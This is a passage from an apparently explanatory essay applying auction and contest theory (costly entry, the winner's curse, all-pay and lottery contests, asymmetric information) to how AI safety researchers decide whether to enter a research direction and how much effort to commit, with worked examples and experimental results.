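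Samuelson's 1985 model has people learn what the item is worth to them before they pay. The values are private and independent, so the result is a cutoff: people with values above it enter and the rest stay out. A bidder exactly at the cutoff v* wins only if nobody else enters. If F(v*) is the chance that any one rival's value is below the cutoff, then in a second-price auction with no minimum price

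v* · F(v*)^(N − 1) = c.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and entry costs 20. With two potential bidders, each enters only if their value is above 44.7. With five, the cutoff rises to 72.5, so extra potential rivals make each person more selective. Ke, Kubitz and Liu (2026) note in *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* that this can reduce both the seller's revenue and the total benefit to everyone involved.

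*Affiliated Common Value Auctions with Costly Entry* (Murto and Välimäki, 2025) provides the closest general theory to the five-researcher example. In its model, many potential bidders see private signals of a common value before deciding whether to pay the entry cost c. Murto and Välimäki find that the most pessimistic bidders may enter alongside the most optimistic ones, while bidders with intermediate signals have no reason to enter.

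A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a licence is worth either 100 or 60, entry costs 20, and each signal is right 70 percent of the time. Bidders submit sealed bids without knowing how many others have entered, and the winner pays its own bid. Under Murto and Välimäki's formulas, a bidder that enters is the only entrant 20 percent of the time if the licence is worth 100 and a third of the time if it is worth 60. A bidder that bids zero wins only when alone, so its expected winnings are 20 in either case. This equals the entry cost whatever the bidder believes about the value, so optimists and pessimists are equally willing to enter.

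An optimistic signal also suggests stiffer competition, as in Rentschler and Turocy's example of a firm considering a new industry. A pessimist expects the licence to be worth less but also expects weaker competition for it. If entry cost more than about 41 in the licence example, the weaker competition would not be enough to attract pessimists, and only optimists would enter.

Murto and Välimäki assume that the item is worth more than the entry cost even in the bad case. For the five researchers, however, a direction that fails is worth nothing, even to someone who has it to themselves. By inference, pessimists have good reason to enter an uncrowded research field only if failure would still produce something more valuable than their other work, such as a negative result that a good journal would publish.

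### Too many possible entrants

When people decide independently, a larger pool of potential entrants can make it more likely that nobody enters. Levin and Smith prove this for common-value auctions in which the seller charges the entry fee that maximises revenue. If the item is worth V on average, the entry probability then satisfies

(1 − q)^(N − 1) · V = c.

The left side is the value one more entrant adds, because with a common value an extra bidder creates value only if nobody else has entered. The chance of no bidders is therefore (c/V)^(N/(N − 1)). If the entry cost is a fifth of the item's value, that chance is 8.9 percent with three potential bidders and 16.7 percent with ten.

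The research example behaves in a similar way when w is 40. The table repeats the earlier calculation for different numbers of researchers.

| Researchers who might enter | Chance that each optimist enters | Chance that nobody tries a direction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 9% |
| 3 | 74% | 11% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% |
| No limit | Close to 0% | 29% |

Adding a second researcher helps a lot, because the two tests are unlikely to both be wrong. Each researcher after the second makes the outcome worse. With an unlimited pool, a working direction is almost as likely to go untried as when only one researcher can try it.

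Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, find a related effect when people search for something valuable, such as the solution to an open scientific problem. Each person in their model has a private cost of searching and a fixed chance of success. Inviting more people can lower the probability that anyone succeeds. Even an unlimited crowd does not guarantee success unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching for its own sake.

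This is a coordination problem, and people who can agree on who enters may avoid it. *Revenue Maximization for Buyers with Outside Options* (Gonczarowski, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Two people each value an item at 3 and have an outside option worth 2, and a randomly chosen participant gets the item free. In one equilibrium only the first person takes part, in another only the second does, and in a third each takes part with probability two thirds. In the third, nobody takes the free item one time in nine.

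The five researchers could similarly agree that only two of them will consider the direction, and that each of the two will enter if their own test is encouraging. With w at 40, entry is worth 45.5 to an optimist in the pair but would be worth only 32.4 to an optimist outside it, so nobody has a reason to break the agreement. The chance that a direction that works goes untried falls from 19 percent to 9 percent. The average number of people working on it stays at about 1.4, so the gain comes entirely from having fewer cases where nobody enters or too many people do.

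Sellers of companies often coordinate entry by asking for non-binding bids before buyers pay for a full investigation. In a laboratory experiment by Ke and colleagues, this procedure raised revenue when entry costs were high, mainly because more people took part than theory predicted. The bidders had private values, so the result may not carry over to a common-value prize. Researchers might likewise coordinate entry by making quick, non-binding statements of interest, although rivals would also learn from these who had found encouraging evidence.

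### When outside options differ

So far, all the researchers have had the same outside option. In reality, one might have a job offer from an AI company and another might be between grants. If each person knows only their own w, they no longer need to randomise. Each enters if their w is below a cutoff, which looks much like a random choice to the others.

Suppose that w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to the researcher's test result. Optimists then enter if their w is below 37.8, and pessimists enter if theirs is below 16.2. A working direction goes untried about 15 percent of the time. If all five researchers had the average w of 50, it would go untried 40 percent of the time. Variation in w helps here because at least one researcher usually has a low w and gives up little by entering.

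However, the entrants are not necessarily the people with the most favorable evidence. A pessimist with a w of 10 enters, while an optimist with a w of 40 stays out. This also makes the absence of rivals harder to interpret. The last researcher in the earlier example would lower their estimate of the chance of success only from 70 percent to 59 percent, because the other four might have had better things to do.

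Whether this kind of selection brings in the most capable people depends on what the differences represent. Gersbach and colleagues interpret a low cost of searching as ability, so able people enter. Outside options may have the opposite effect, since the researchers most likely to solve a problem may also have the best alternative jobs. Both effects are presumably present in AI safety, but the models do not show which is larger.

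People also differ in how much risk they accept. Palfrey and Pevnitskaya (2008) ran an experiment in which potential bidders chose between an auction and a known outside payment. The people who entered were less risk-averse. Risk-averse people tend to bid more to avoid losing, so bids were lower than in auctions where everyone had to take part. More people entered than the theory predicted, and the winner's curse cannot explain the extra entry because the values were private.

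### What people do in experiments

The experiment in Cox, Dinkin and Swarthout (2001), *Endogenous Entry and Exit in Common Value Auctions*, contains most parts of the research problem. Each participant was offered a "safe haven", a sure income that varied from person to person and that they had to give up in order to bid. Those who entered received independent private signals that were correct on average, then bid in a common-value auction. Later work cites the experiment as evidence that costly entry weakens the winner's curse. The five-researcher example suggests that this is partly because a high outside option reduces the number of rivals, and winning against fewer rivals lowers the winner's estimate by less. At a w of 40, winning lowers an optimist's estimate from 70 percent to about 63, compared with 54.5 when all the optimists enter.

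Participants in that experiment got their signals after entering, so a decision to stay out could not reveal any private evidence. The design is therefore closer to Levin and Smith's model than to a case where researchers run pilots before deciding whether to enter.

*Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) studied entry into a lottery contest, with 216 students in groups of six playing 41 rounds. In each round, students chose between competing for a prize of 120 points and taking an outside payment, which was 6 points in some groups and 48 in others. Entrants then chose how much of a 120-point endowment to spend, and in half of the groups they first learned how many others had entered.

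The prediction follows from what entrants should earn after subtracting their spending. A lone entrant gets 120 without spending anything, two entrants should each earn 30, and three should each earn 13.3. In equilibrium, each student enters with the probability that makes the average of these payoffs equal to the outside payment. Telling entrants how many rivals they have should not change that probability. The table gives the results from rounds 26 to 40, after behaviour had settled.

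| Outside payment | Entrants told how many entered? | Predicted entry | Observed entry | Predicted spending | Observed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 77% | 57% | 19.9 | 35.4 |
| 6 | No | 77% | 48% | 19.9 | 44.6 |
| 48 | Yes | 23% | 37% | 20.5 | 45.7 |
| 48 | No | 23% | 36% | 20.5 | 28.9 |

The students entered less often when the outside payment was higher, but they responded much too weakly to it. Too few entered when the payment was low, and too many entered when it was high. Disclosure raised entry when the outside payment was 6 and had no significant effect when it was 48. More risk-averse students entered less often.

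Entrants overspent, so entry was also a worse choice than the predicted payoffs suggest. A rough estimate from the averages in the table, treating students' entry decisions as independent, is that entrants lost slightly in both conditions with an outside payment of 6. With an outside payment of 48, they earned about 5 points if they knew the number of rivals and about 23 if they did not. By this estimate, the average entrant would have done better to stay out in all four conditions. The low entry at an outside payment of 6 would have been a mistake only if students could expect their rivals to spend sensibly, but the rivals overspent.

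Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2023) found the same pattern in *Contests with entry fees*, with fees in place of an outside payment. They had 120 people compete in groups of two or three for a prize of 100, with entry fees of 0, 11, 25, 40, 70 and 110. In theory, everyone enters if the fee is at most the prize divided by the square of the group size, which is 25 for pairs and 11.1 for groups of three. Above that, entry should fall steadily. For pairs, it should be 80 percent at a fee of 40, 40 percent at 70 and zero once the fee reaches 100.

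Too few people entered at low fees and too many at high ones. This is partly unavoidable at the extremes, because when people should always enter, their only possible mistake is to stay out, and the reverse is true when they should never enter. The intermediate cases are better evidence, and in four of the five conditions where theory predicts that people will enter some of the time, they entered more often than predicted.

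A third experiment, by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, let people enter one after another and showed everyone how many had already entered. Seeing the number of rivals did not remove the error. According to Boosey and colleagues, larger prizes attracted more people, but entry exceeded the prediction when the prize was small and fell short of it when the prize was large.

This repeated pattern may arise because people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not every time. Such noise lowers entry where nearly everyone should enter and raises it where hardly anyone should. Boosey and colleagues report that quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of this kind of noise, fits their entry rates quite well. Everyone in these contests knew exactly what the prize was worth, so excess entry in them is not evidence of the winner's curse. A common-value research contest could have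 both excess entry from noisy choices and the winner's curse.

*Experimental Evidence on the Endogenous Entry of Bidders in Internet Auctions* supports the idea that entry is partly random. In its field experiment with sealed-bid auctions of collectible trading cards, bidders behaved as if submitting a bid was costly. Their participation fitted a mixed-strategy equilibrium better than one in which a fixed set of people always enters.

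If people entered correctly, entrants and those who stayed out would earn about the same. Sisak (2011), in *Heterogeneity in Contests*, tested this in experiments with John Morgan and found that entrants earned systematically less. In one version, entrants received fixed payoffs that depended only on how many had entered, and in others they competed in a contest. The outside option could be a sure payment, a coin flip or a second contest. The gap in earnings grew when either option became riskier or depended more on what other people did.

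This matters to researchers because w is seldom a sure payment. The alternative to entering one contest is often to apply for a different grant or to race other teams on a different problem. By inference, researchers who choose between two contests are more likely to misjudge entry than those who can fall back on a secure salary. They should be wary of using the full value of the other prize as their w, because they give up only that prize multiplied by their chance of winning it, minus what they would spend trying.

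## Choosing how much effort to commit

The five researchers in the last section all put in the same effort, so they only had to decide whether to enter. In most contests, entrants also choose how hard to work. The right amount of effort depends on how the contest picks its winner and on what each entrant knows about the others' evidence.

### When everyone has the same evidence

Suppose the five researchers have all read the same encouraging pilot study and have no evidence of their own. Each puts the chance that the direction works at 70 percent. The lead is worth 100 if the direction works, so it is worth 70 on average. The winner's curse does not arise here, because all five researchers have the same estimate.

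Suppose also that this is a lottery contest, in which the chance of winning equals one's share of total effort. A researcher who spends x while the others spend Y in total expects to gain

70 · x/(x + Y) − x.

The best x is the point at which one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when 70 · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. In equilibrium all n entrants spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x. Writing E[V] for the average value of the prize, each entrant spends

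x = E[V] · (n − 1)/n².

Each entrant wins E[V]/n on average and keeps E[V]/n² after subtracting its effort. With five entrants, each spends 11.2 and gains 2.8 on average. Together they spend 56, which is 80 percent of the prize's expected value. Economists call this share rent dissipation.

| Entrants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
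| 3 | 15.6 | 46.7 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 52.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 63 | 0.7 |

Each extra entrant makes the others work less, but total effort still rises. Rentschler (2010) proves in *Asymmetric Information in Common-Value Auctions and Contests* that the same is true when one entrant has private evidence about the prize.

The expected gain falls with the square of the number of entrants, so even a small outside option reduces the number of researchers who should enter. Effort is now counted separately, so w is only what a researcher would gain from other work, minus the effort that work takes. If w is 3, a fifth entrant would do better elsewhere, so only four researchers should compete. If w is 5, only three should.

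These figures assume that rivals spend the equilibrium amount. If they spend a different total, Y, the best reply is √(70Y) − Y. For example, if each of the four rivals spends 16.8, which is 50% more than the equilibrium amount, the best reply drops from 11.2 to 1.4 and the expected gain almost disappears. Once the rivals' total reaches 70, the best reply is to spend nothing. Overspending on this scale is common in the laboratory. In the experiment by Boosey and colleagues, entrants spent between 1.4 and 2.2 times the predicted amount. A researcher should therefore plan for what rivals will probably spend, even if it exceeds the equilibrium amount.

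### When good news about the prize is bad news about the competition

If each team has its own private evidence and the contest is an all-pay auction, a high signal suggests both a more valuable prize and tougher competition, as in the first section's example of a firm entering a new industry. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019) study this conflict in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, which covers contests with two possible signals and any number of contestants. Their earlier version, *All-Pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (2017), calls the two sides of the conflict the valuation effect and the competition effect.

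The competition effect does more harm here than in an ordinary auction, because losing teams can't recover their effort. A team that works just hard enough to beat discouraged rivals wastes all that effort whenever it faces an encouraged one. An encouraged team has more reason than a discouraged one to expect an encouraged rival.

Better evidence therefore justifies more effort only if the valuation effect is strong enough. As in the first section, let h(l|k) be the probability that a rival has signal l when one's own signal is k, and let V(k, l) be the expected value of the prize given both signals. In a contest between two players, effort rises with the signal if

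h(l|k) · V(k, l) is larger for a higher k, whatever l is.

In other words, someone with a higher signal must expect to gain more from beating each type of rival, after allowing for how likely that type is. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan published such a condition in 1997 for signals on a continuous scale, and Ron Siegel published one in 2014 for a finite set of signals. Chi and colleagues show that with only two possible signals, it is enough to check the case in which every rival has the low one. If the condition fails in that case, effort does not reliably rise with the signal.

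Aycinena, Baltaduonis and Rentschler (2019), in *Valuation structure in incomplete information contests*, point out that the condition fails in the design that most common-value auction experiments use. The licence auction in the second section has the same design. A company that forecasts $120,000 instead of $100,000 expects a better licence, but it also expects its rivals' forecasts to be about $20,000 higher, so it has no reason to think it is ahead of them. If the companies had to compete through effort they couldn't recover, a higher forecast would not always justify more effort.

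### A worked case with two players

Rentschler and Turocy (2015), in *Highly Competitive Contests*, study a case simple enough to solve by hand. A prize is worth either 15 or 30 to both players, with even odds. Each player sees a private signal of 15 or 30, which matches the true value with probability p. The players' errors are independent. An optimist is a player whose signal is 30, and a pessimist is one whose signal is 15.

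To check the condition, suppose the rival is a pessimist. For an optimist, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and the prize is then worth 22.5 on average because the two signals cancel out. Multiplying these gives 45p(1 − p). The corresponding product for a pessimist is 15p² + 30(1 − p)². The optimist's product is at least as large when

p/(1 − p) ≤ 30/15,

which means that the signals can be right at most two thirds of the time.

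When signals are right 60 percent of the time, the products are 10.8 for the optimist and 10.2 for the pessimist, so the condition holds. In equilibrium, pessimists choose their effort at random between 0 and 10.2, and optimists choose theirs between 10.2 and 23.4. An optimist always beats a pessimist and gains 0.6 on average, the difference between the two products, while a pessimist breaks even on average.

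When signals are right 90 percent of the time, the products are 4.05 and 12.45. If pessimists still spread their effort up to 12.45, an optimist who spent that much would win only 4.05 on average and would do better to spend nothing. So optimists must sometimes make small efforts. In equilibrium, pessimists spend between 0 and 14.1, and optimists spend between 0 and 28.5. The optimists' choices fall in the pessimists' range 41 percent of the time. An optimist now beats a pessimist only 79 percent of the time, and both expect to gain nothing.

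Better evidence has left the optimist slightly worse off, because the rival's evidence has improved too. With signals this accurate, an optimist has an 82 percent chance of facing another optimist, and the two compete away the prize's full value.

### Why contestants can use up the whole prize

The zero gain in the second case is an example of full rent dissipation, in which the contestants' combined spending equals the expected value of the prize. Chi and colleagues prove that with two possible signals this happens whenever the condition fails. In their proof, as in the two-team backdoor contest, every effort level that a player sometimes chooses must give the same expected gain. When the condition fails, optimists sometimes spend close to nothing. A player who spends nothing never wins and gains nothing, so every other effort level an optimist chooses must also give an expected gain of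 zero.

Extra rivals make the condition harder to meet. For a prize with two possible values and even odds, the result of Chi and colleagues implies that effort rises with the signal only if

(p/(1 − p))^(n − 1) ≤ (high value)/(low value).

The table shows the most accurate signals that still satisfy this.

| Contestants | If the high value is twice the low value | If it is ten times the low value |
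|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 56.4% |

With ten contestants and a prize worth either 15 or 30, signals barely more accurate than a coin flip are enough to stop effort from rising reliably with how favorable the signal is. Chi and colleagues prove that for a prize of pure common value, the condition for this relationship always fails once there are enough contestants. A contestant with a favorable signal who makes a moderate effort can win only if every rival has an unfavorable one. In a large field, that is plausible only if the prize is worth the lower amount, which the contestant's own signal makes unlikely.

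This proof assumes that the prize is worth something even in the bad case. If a research direction is worth nothing when it fails, the ratio on the right is infinite and the condition holds for any number of teams. Optimists and pessimists then care only about what happens if the direction works. They face the same rivals in that case, but the optimist thinks success is more likely. This suggests that more favorable evidence justifies more effort on an all-or-nothing safety problem, but perhaps not on one where the winner is sure to get a useful result and only its importance is uncertain.

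The distinction has little effect on what a team earns in a crowded contest. If the five researchers again had their own tests, each right 70 percent of the time, and competed in an all-pay auction for a lead worth 100, an optimist would expect to gain only 0.32.

Contestants with high signals always earn less in an all-pay auction than in an ordinary one. In the example with values of 15 and 30, such a contestant would gain about 1.4 in an ordinary auction and 0.6 in an all-pay auction with the less accurate signals, and about 1.3 and nothing with the more accurate ones. Chi and colleagues also show that the all-pay auction raises more in total when the prize has a common value. Rent dissipation is a loss to the contestants, but in a research contest their effort may still benefit whoever uses the results.

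When values are partly private, it also matters who wins. Suppose the prize is worth 15 to some contestants and 30 to others. A hidden state determines, with even odds, whether 90 percent of contestants have the lower value or 90 percent have the higher one. According to a formula in the 2017 paper, the winner is someone with the lower value about 42 percent of the time, however many contestants there are. Contestants with the higher value hold back because they expect many others like themselves. This suggests that the team that could make the best use of a solution may not win a crowded safety contest.

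With more than two possible signals, each team's exact effort is harder to predict. *An Analysis of the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Common Values* (2018) shows that once the link between signals and effort breaks, a contest can have several symmetric equilibria. A player with a given signal earns the same in all of them, so a team can still work out what the contest is worth to it.

### What people spend in experiments

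Rentschler and Turocy tested the two-player case at a university in Guatemala. They ran five versions of the contest, each with 12 pairs of participants who stayed together for 40 rounds. Two versions used the common-value prize described above, with signals that were right 60 or 90 percent of the time. In the other three, each player's signal was exactly what the prize was worth to them, and the two players' values were unrelated in one version, weakly related in another and strongly related in the third.

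To measure how clearly people separated high signals from low ones, the researchers compared every bid a participant made after a high signal with every bid the same person made after a low one. The last two columns give the share of these comparisons in which the high-signal bid was larger.

| Prize | p | Low-signal bid, predicted | Observed | High-signal bid, predicted | Observed | High signal wins, predicted | Observed |
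|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common value | 0.6 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 100% | 70% |
| Common value | 0.9 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 79% | 77% |
| Private value | 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 100% | 93% |
| Private value | 0.6 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 19.0 | 100% | 85% |
| Private value | 0.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 84% | 83% |

The theory predicted bids fairly well for private values, where people separated their bids less as values became more closely related. For common values, people did the reverse of what the theory predicted. They separated their bids less when signals were poor, even though an optimist should always have outbid a pessimist in that case.

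Most of this failure came from the pessimists. With the poor signals, optimists on average bid almost exactly what the theory predicted, but pessimists bid more than twice the predicted amount. The close match between bids and theory with the accurate signals is weak support for the theory, because anyone who bids somewhat more after good news would produce a similar figure.

In the second half of the common-value contests, players lost money on average with either signal. With the poor signals, pessimists lost 3.75 per round and optimists lost 1.43. With the accurate signals, the losses were 2.68 and 1.72. Each pair's combined bids averaged 28.8 and 30.7 for a prize worth 22.5 on average. With so few pairs, however, Rentschler and Turocy found a statistically clear excess only for private values. As players gained experience, bids moved toward the predicted pattern in the private-value contests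 but away from it in the common-value ones.

In the second half of the contests with poor signals, 22 percent of optimists' bids and 16 percent of pessimists' bids were higher than the prize's expected value given the signal. These bids would have lost money on average even if they had always won. The winner's curse cannot explain all such bids, because in one private-value version, players who knew the prize was worth exactly 15 to them still bid more than 15 in 16 percent of cases.

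The experiment by Aycinena and colleagues better isolates the curse, because one player's signal contained no information about anyone else's. A high signal therefore raised a player's estimate of the prize without changing their estimate of the competition. In the experiment, 144 students competed in groups of four for 40 rounds, with new groups each round. In the common-value version, the prize was a publicly known amount plus the average of four private signals, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50.

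Suppose the known amount is 25 and a player's signal is 20. Before considering what winning implies, the player expects the other three signals to average 25 and values the prize at 48.75. But if players with higher signals commit more effort, this player wins only when the other three signals are all below 20, in which case they average 10 and the prize is worth 37.5. The player also has only a 6 percent chance of winning, so the equilibrium effort is 2.3. With a signal of 40, the prize is worth 50 to a winner, the chance of winning is 51 percent, and the equilibrium effort is 24.3.

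The students spent 18.1 on average, while the theory predicted 11.9. Many spent almost nothing, and many others spent a great deal. The table compares the common-value version with one in which players knew what the prize was worth to them and one in which the prize's value had both private and common parts.

| Prize | Efforts above the prize's value conditional on winning | The same, among winners | Combined spending as a share of the prize | Predicted share |
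|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 4% | 12% | 120% | 76% |
| Both parts | 12% | 31% | 123% | 75% |
| Common value | 22% | 58% | 151% | 91% |

More than half of the winners in the common-value contests spent more than the prize's expected value, given that they had won. This overspending became less common with practice but did not stop. In the private-value contests, it had almost disappeared by the second half.

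Aycinena and colleagues suspect that players overlooked what they could infer from winning, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it with their design. The average loss was also the same in all three versions, about 5.7 per round, so uncertainty about the prize mainly changed how people lost money. A team that corrects perfectly for the winner's curse could therefore still spend too much.

Private evidence may encourage overspending. Rentschler's dissertation compares experiments in which only one of two players had a signal with others in which neither did. In both all-pay auctions and lottery contests, people with a signal were much more likely to spend above the break-even level than people without one. This suggests that a safety team may need a firm limit most when it has just run a promising pilot.

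### Setting a limit before starting

A team can use these results to set a limit on its effort in four steps:

1. List several levels of effort and estimate what the prize would be worth if the team won at each one.
2. Estimate the chance of winning at each level, using what rivals have spent in similar contests.
3. Multiply the two and subtract the effort. Choose the level with the highest result, and enter only if that result is above w.
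4. Set the limit at the highest effort that would still leave more than w.

The first step needs a separate estimate for each level of effort because the correction for winning is largest when a team spends little. In the two-team backdoor contest, an encouraged team that spends $36,000 can beat only a discouraged rival, so winning lowers its estimate of the probability that the approach works from 70 to 50 percent. If it spends $232,000, it beats any rival, so winning leaves its estimate at 70 percent.

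The third step gives the following results for the lottery contest with a prize worth 70. The first column of gains applies if the four rivals together spend the equilibrium total of 44.8, and the second applies if they together spend 60.

| Effort | Expected gain if rivals spend 44.8 | Expected gain if rivals spend 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 11.2 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 18.3 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| 25.2 | 0 | −4.5 |
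| 40 | −7.0 | −12.0 |

If w is 2 and the rivals spend 44.8, the researcher should aim to spend 11.2 and never spend more than 18.3. If the rivals spend 60, the researcher can't gain as much as 2 at any level of effort, so they should stay out. A researcher who thinks the two cases equally likely should also stay out, because the best average gain is only about 1.4.

A team should change its limit only when the evidence about the prize, the rivals or the outside option changes. It is probably overcommitted if it has raised its limit because of what it has already spent, or if it would have planned the same effort after a discouraging pilot, much as the pessimists in Guatemala did.

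Another check is to multiply the planned effort by the number of similar researchers and compare the total with the prize. If each of five researchers plans to spend 16, they will spend 80 in total on a prize worth 70. Their plans cannot all be right, and a researcher with no particular advantage should assume that 16 is too much.

A team that cares about the public benefit can reasonably commit more effort than the rival prize alone would justify, but only to the extent that the extra effort raises the chance that at least one team succeeds.

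## Competing against better-informed rivals

In the contests described so far, most entrants had evidence of similar quality. But sometimes an entrant who knows only the odds competes with others who know what the prize is worth. For example, a company may have tested a detection method on a model it has not released, while an outside researcher can only guess how the test went.

*Multi-player contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2012) proves two results about contests for a common-value prize in which more effort improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. If the prize is always worth something, everyone takes part. If it may be worth nothing, all the uninformed players compete when there are fewer than a threshold number of informed players, and otherwise none of them do.

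### When to stay out

The paper's abstract does not give the threshold, but we can calculate it for the lottery contest. Suppose the prize is worth V with probability p and nothing otherwise, and k informed players know whether it is worth V. If it is worth nothing, they spend nothing. If it is worth V and no uninformed player competes, they spend V(k − 1)/k in total, by the formula for contestants with equal information.

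Now an uninformed player considers adding a first small unit of effort. If the prize has value, that unit wins a share of V worth k/(k − 1). If not, the player gets nothing back. The average return is therefore

pk/(k − 1),

and the effort pays for itself only if this is above 1, which means that k must be below 1/(1 − p). The uninformed quit once k reaches that number. When p is 0.7, the number is 3.33, so they take part against three informed rivals and quit against four.

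With m uninformed players competing, total effort when the prize has value is V(k + m − 1)/(k + m/p). Uninformed players spend something only if that total is below pV, which again reduces to k < 1/(1 − p). This condition doesn't depend on m, so the uninformed players either all compete or all stay out, as Wärneryd found.

The table gives results for a single uninformed player when V is 100 and p is 0.7. The last column shows what that player would gain by learning the prize's value before the contest.

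| Informed rivals | Return on first unit of effort | Equilibrium effort | Expected gain | Expected gain if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high | 17.0 | 11.9 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

Taking part against three informed rivals is barely worthwhile. In general, a lone uninformed player below the threshold gains

pV · ((1 − k(1 − p))/(1 + pk))²,

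which shrinks quickly as k approaches the threshold. A fixed entry cost of 1 would keep the player out against three rivals, and a cost of 2 would keep them out against two. An outside option has the same effect.

An entry cost also deters informed players, but it hurts them less because they pay it only when the prize has value. If the entry cost is 7, four informed players cannot all profit, because each would gain only 6.25 before paying it, so one stays out. The uninformed player still has no reason to enter, because it would gain only 0.07 before the entry cost by competing against the other three.

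Real rivals may also overspend, as people with private evidence often did in Rentschler's experiments. If three informed rivals spent 10 percent more than predicted, the uninformed player's first unit of effort would return only 0.95 units, so that player should quit.

### When failure still pays something

The threshold disappears if the prize is always worth something. Suppose it is worth 10 in the bad case instead of nothing. Informed players then compete in the bad case too, but they spend less because their effort is proportional to the prize's value. A first unit of effort returns k/(k − 1) in both cases, which is always above 1.

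However, the uninformed player may take part but spend little. With four informed rivals and a 70 percent chance that the prize is worth 100, the player spends about 5.0 and gains about 1.3. The player would never spend more than 10. At that level, informed rivals don't compete for the small prize, so more effort could only help win the large one, where the competition is too strong to justify it. An entry cost of 2 would again keep the player out.

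### Winning more often and earning less

When there are only two players, the uninformed one can win more often than the informed one. Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, derives this for a lottery contest with two possible prize values. Suppose they are 25 and 100, with even odds. The uninformed player's equilibrium effort is

x = (E[√V])²/4,

which is 7.5²/4, or 14.1. This is what someone would spend on a prize worth 56.25, although the average value is 62.5. The informed player's best reply is √(xV) − x, which is 4.7 when the prize is worth 25 and 23.4 when it is worth 100. This also averages 14.1.

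The uninformed player wins 75 percent of the time when the prize is small and 37.5 percent when it is large, or 56 percent overall. Two thirds of its wins are small prizes, so the average prize it wins is worth only 50. The player already allows for this winner's curse in its reduced effort.

Both players exert the same effort on average, but the informed player concentrates it on contests where the prize is large. Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so the informed player wins fewer contests than the rival, who spreads effort evenly. The informed player still earns more because it wins the more valuable contests.

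*Common-value contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2013) shows that the two players win equally often in an all-pay auction. *Common-Value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2013) derives the only equilibrium. With the same prize values, the informed player picks an effort uniformly at random between 0 and 12.5 when the prize is small, and between 12.5 and 62.5 when it is large. The uninformed player uses each range half the time.

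Both players have the same overall spread of effort because, in each range, an extra unit must raise either player's chance of winning by the same amount to be worthwhile. In the upper range, where extra effort makes a difference only when the prize is worth 100, that amount is one percentage point. In the lower range, where the prize at stake is 25, it is four points. Each player's spread of effort determines how much an extra unit raises the other's chance of winning, so the two spreads must match.

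| | Lottery, uninformed | Lottery, informed | All-pay, uninformed | All-pay, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 14.1 | 14.1 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Chance of winning | 56% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Average prize when winning | 50 | 78.6 | 43.8 | 81.3 |
| Expected gain | 14.1 | 20.3 | 0 | 18.8 |

A player's win rate is a poor guide to whether a contest was worth entering. An uninformed player could win more than half of a series of lottery contests and still earn less than a better-informed rival.

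In both forms, total effort is lower than it would be with equal information. It falls from 31.3 to 28.1 in the lottery contest and from 62.5 to 43.8 in the all-pay auction. Wärneryd first established the effect for the lottery contest in *Information in Conflicts*. The drop in effort matters to a funder deciding whether to publish what it knows.

### More players and limits on spending

The uninformed player's higher win rate does not extend to larger lottery contests. *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one informed player faces seven uninformed ones for a prize equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. The informed player spends nothing when the prize is worth 1, yet wins 13.1 percent of the time overall, compared with 12.4 percent for each of the others.

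*Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under mild conditions, a better-informed player earns at least as much as a less-informed one in lottery contests with any number of players. The paper assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. It leaves open whether the result holds when each additional unit costs more than the last, as it might for a small team that is short of staff.

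Poorly informed players do worse in all-pay auctions, where the highest score always wins, than in contests that leave room for chance. The 2013 paper by Einy and colleagues shows that when players can be ranked by how much they know, there is an equilibrium in which only the two best informed compete, even if the prize always has value. The less informed of those two expects to gain nothing, so someone who knows even less cannot expect to do better. An outsider should therefore be more reluctant to enter an all-pay auction.

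A limit on spending can reverse the informed player's advantage. In an example from the same paper, two players compete for a prize worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and neither may spend more than five sixths. The uninformed player always spends the maximum. The informed player does the same when the prize is worth 2 or 3, and each gets half of it on average. When the prize is worth 1, half of it would not cover the maximum spend, so the informed player leaves it to the rival. The uninformed player gains 0.33 on average and the informed player 0.28. By inference, strict limits on computing time in a research contest could have a similar effect if they stop informed teams from using more than everyone else on the best prizes.

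### When to pay for information

The value of information about the prize is how much it changes a player's expected gain, which depends on who else has the information. In the lottery contest for a prize worth 25 or 100, two uninformed players each expect to gain 15.6. If one learns the prize's value, that player's expected gain rises by 4.7 and the other's falls by 1.6. If the second player then learns it too, both expect to gain 15.6 again, minus what they paid for the information.

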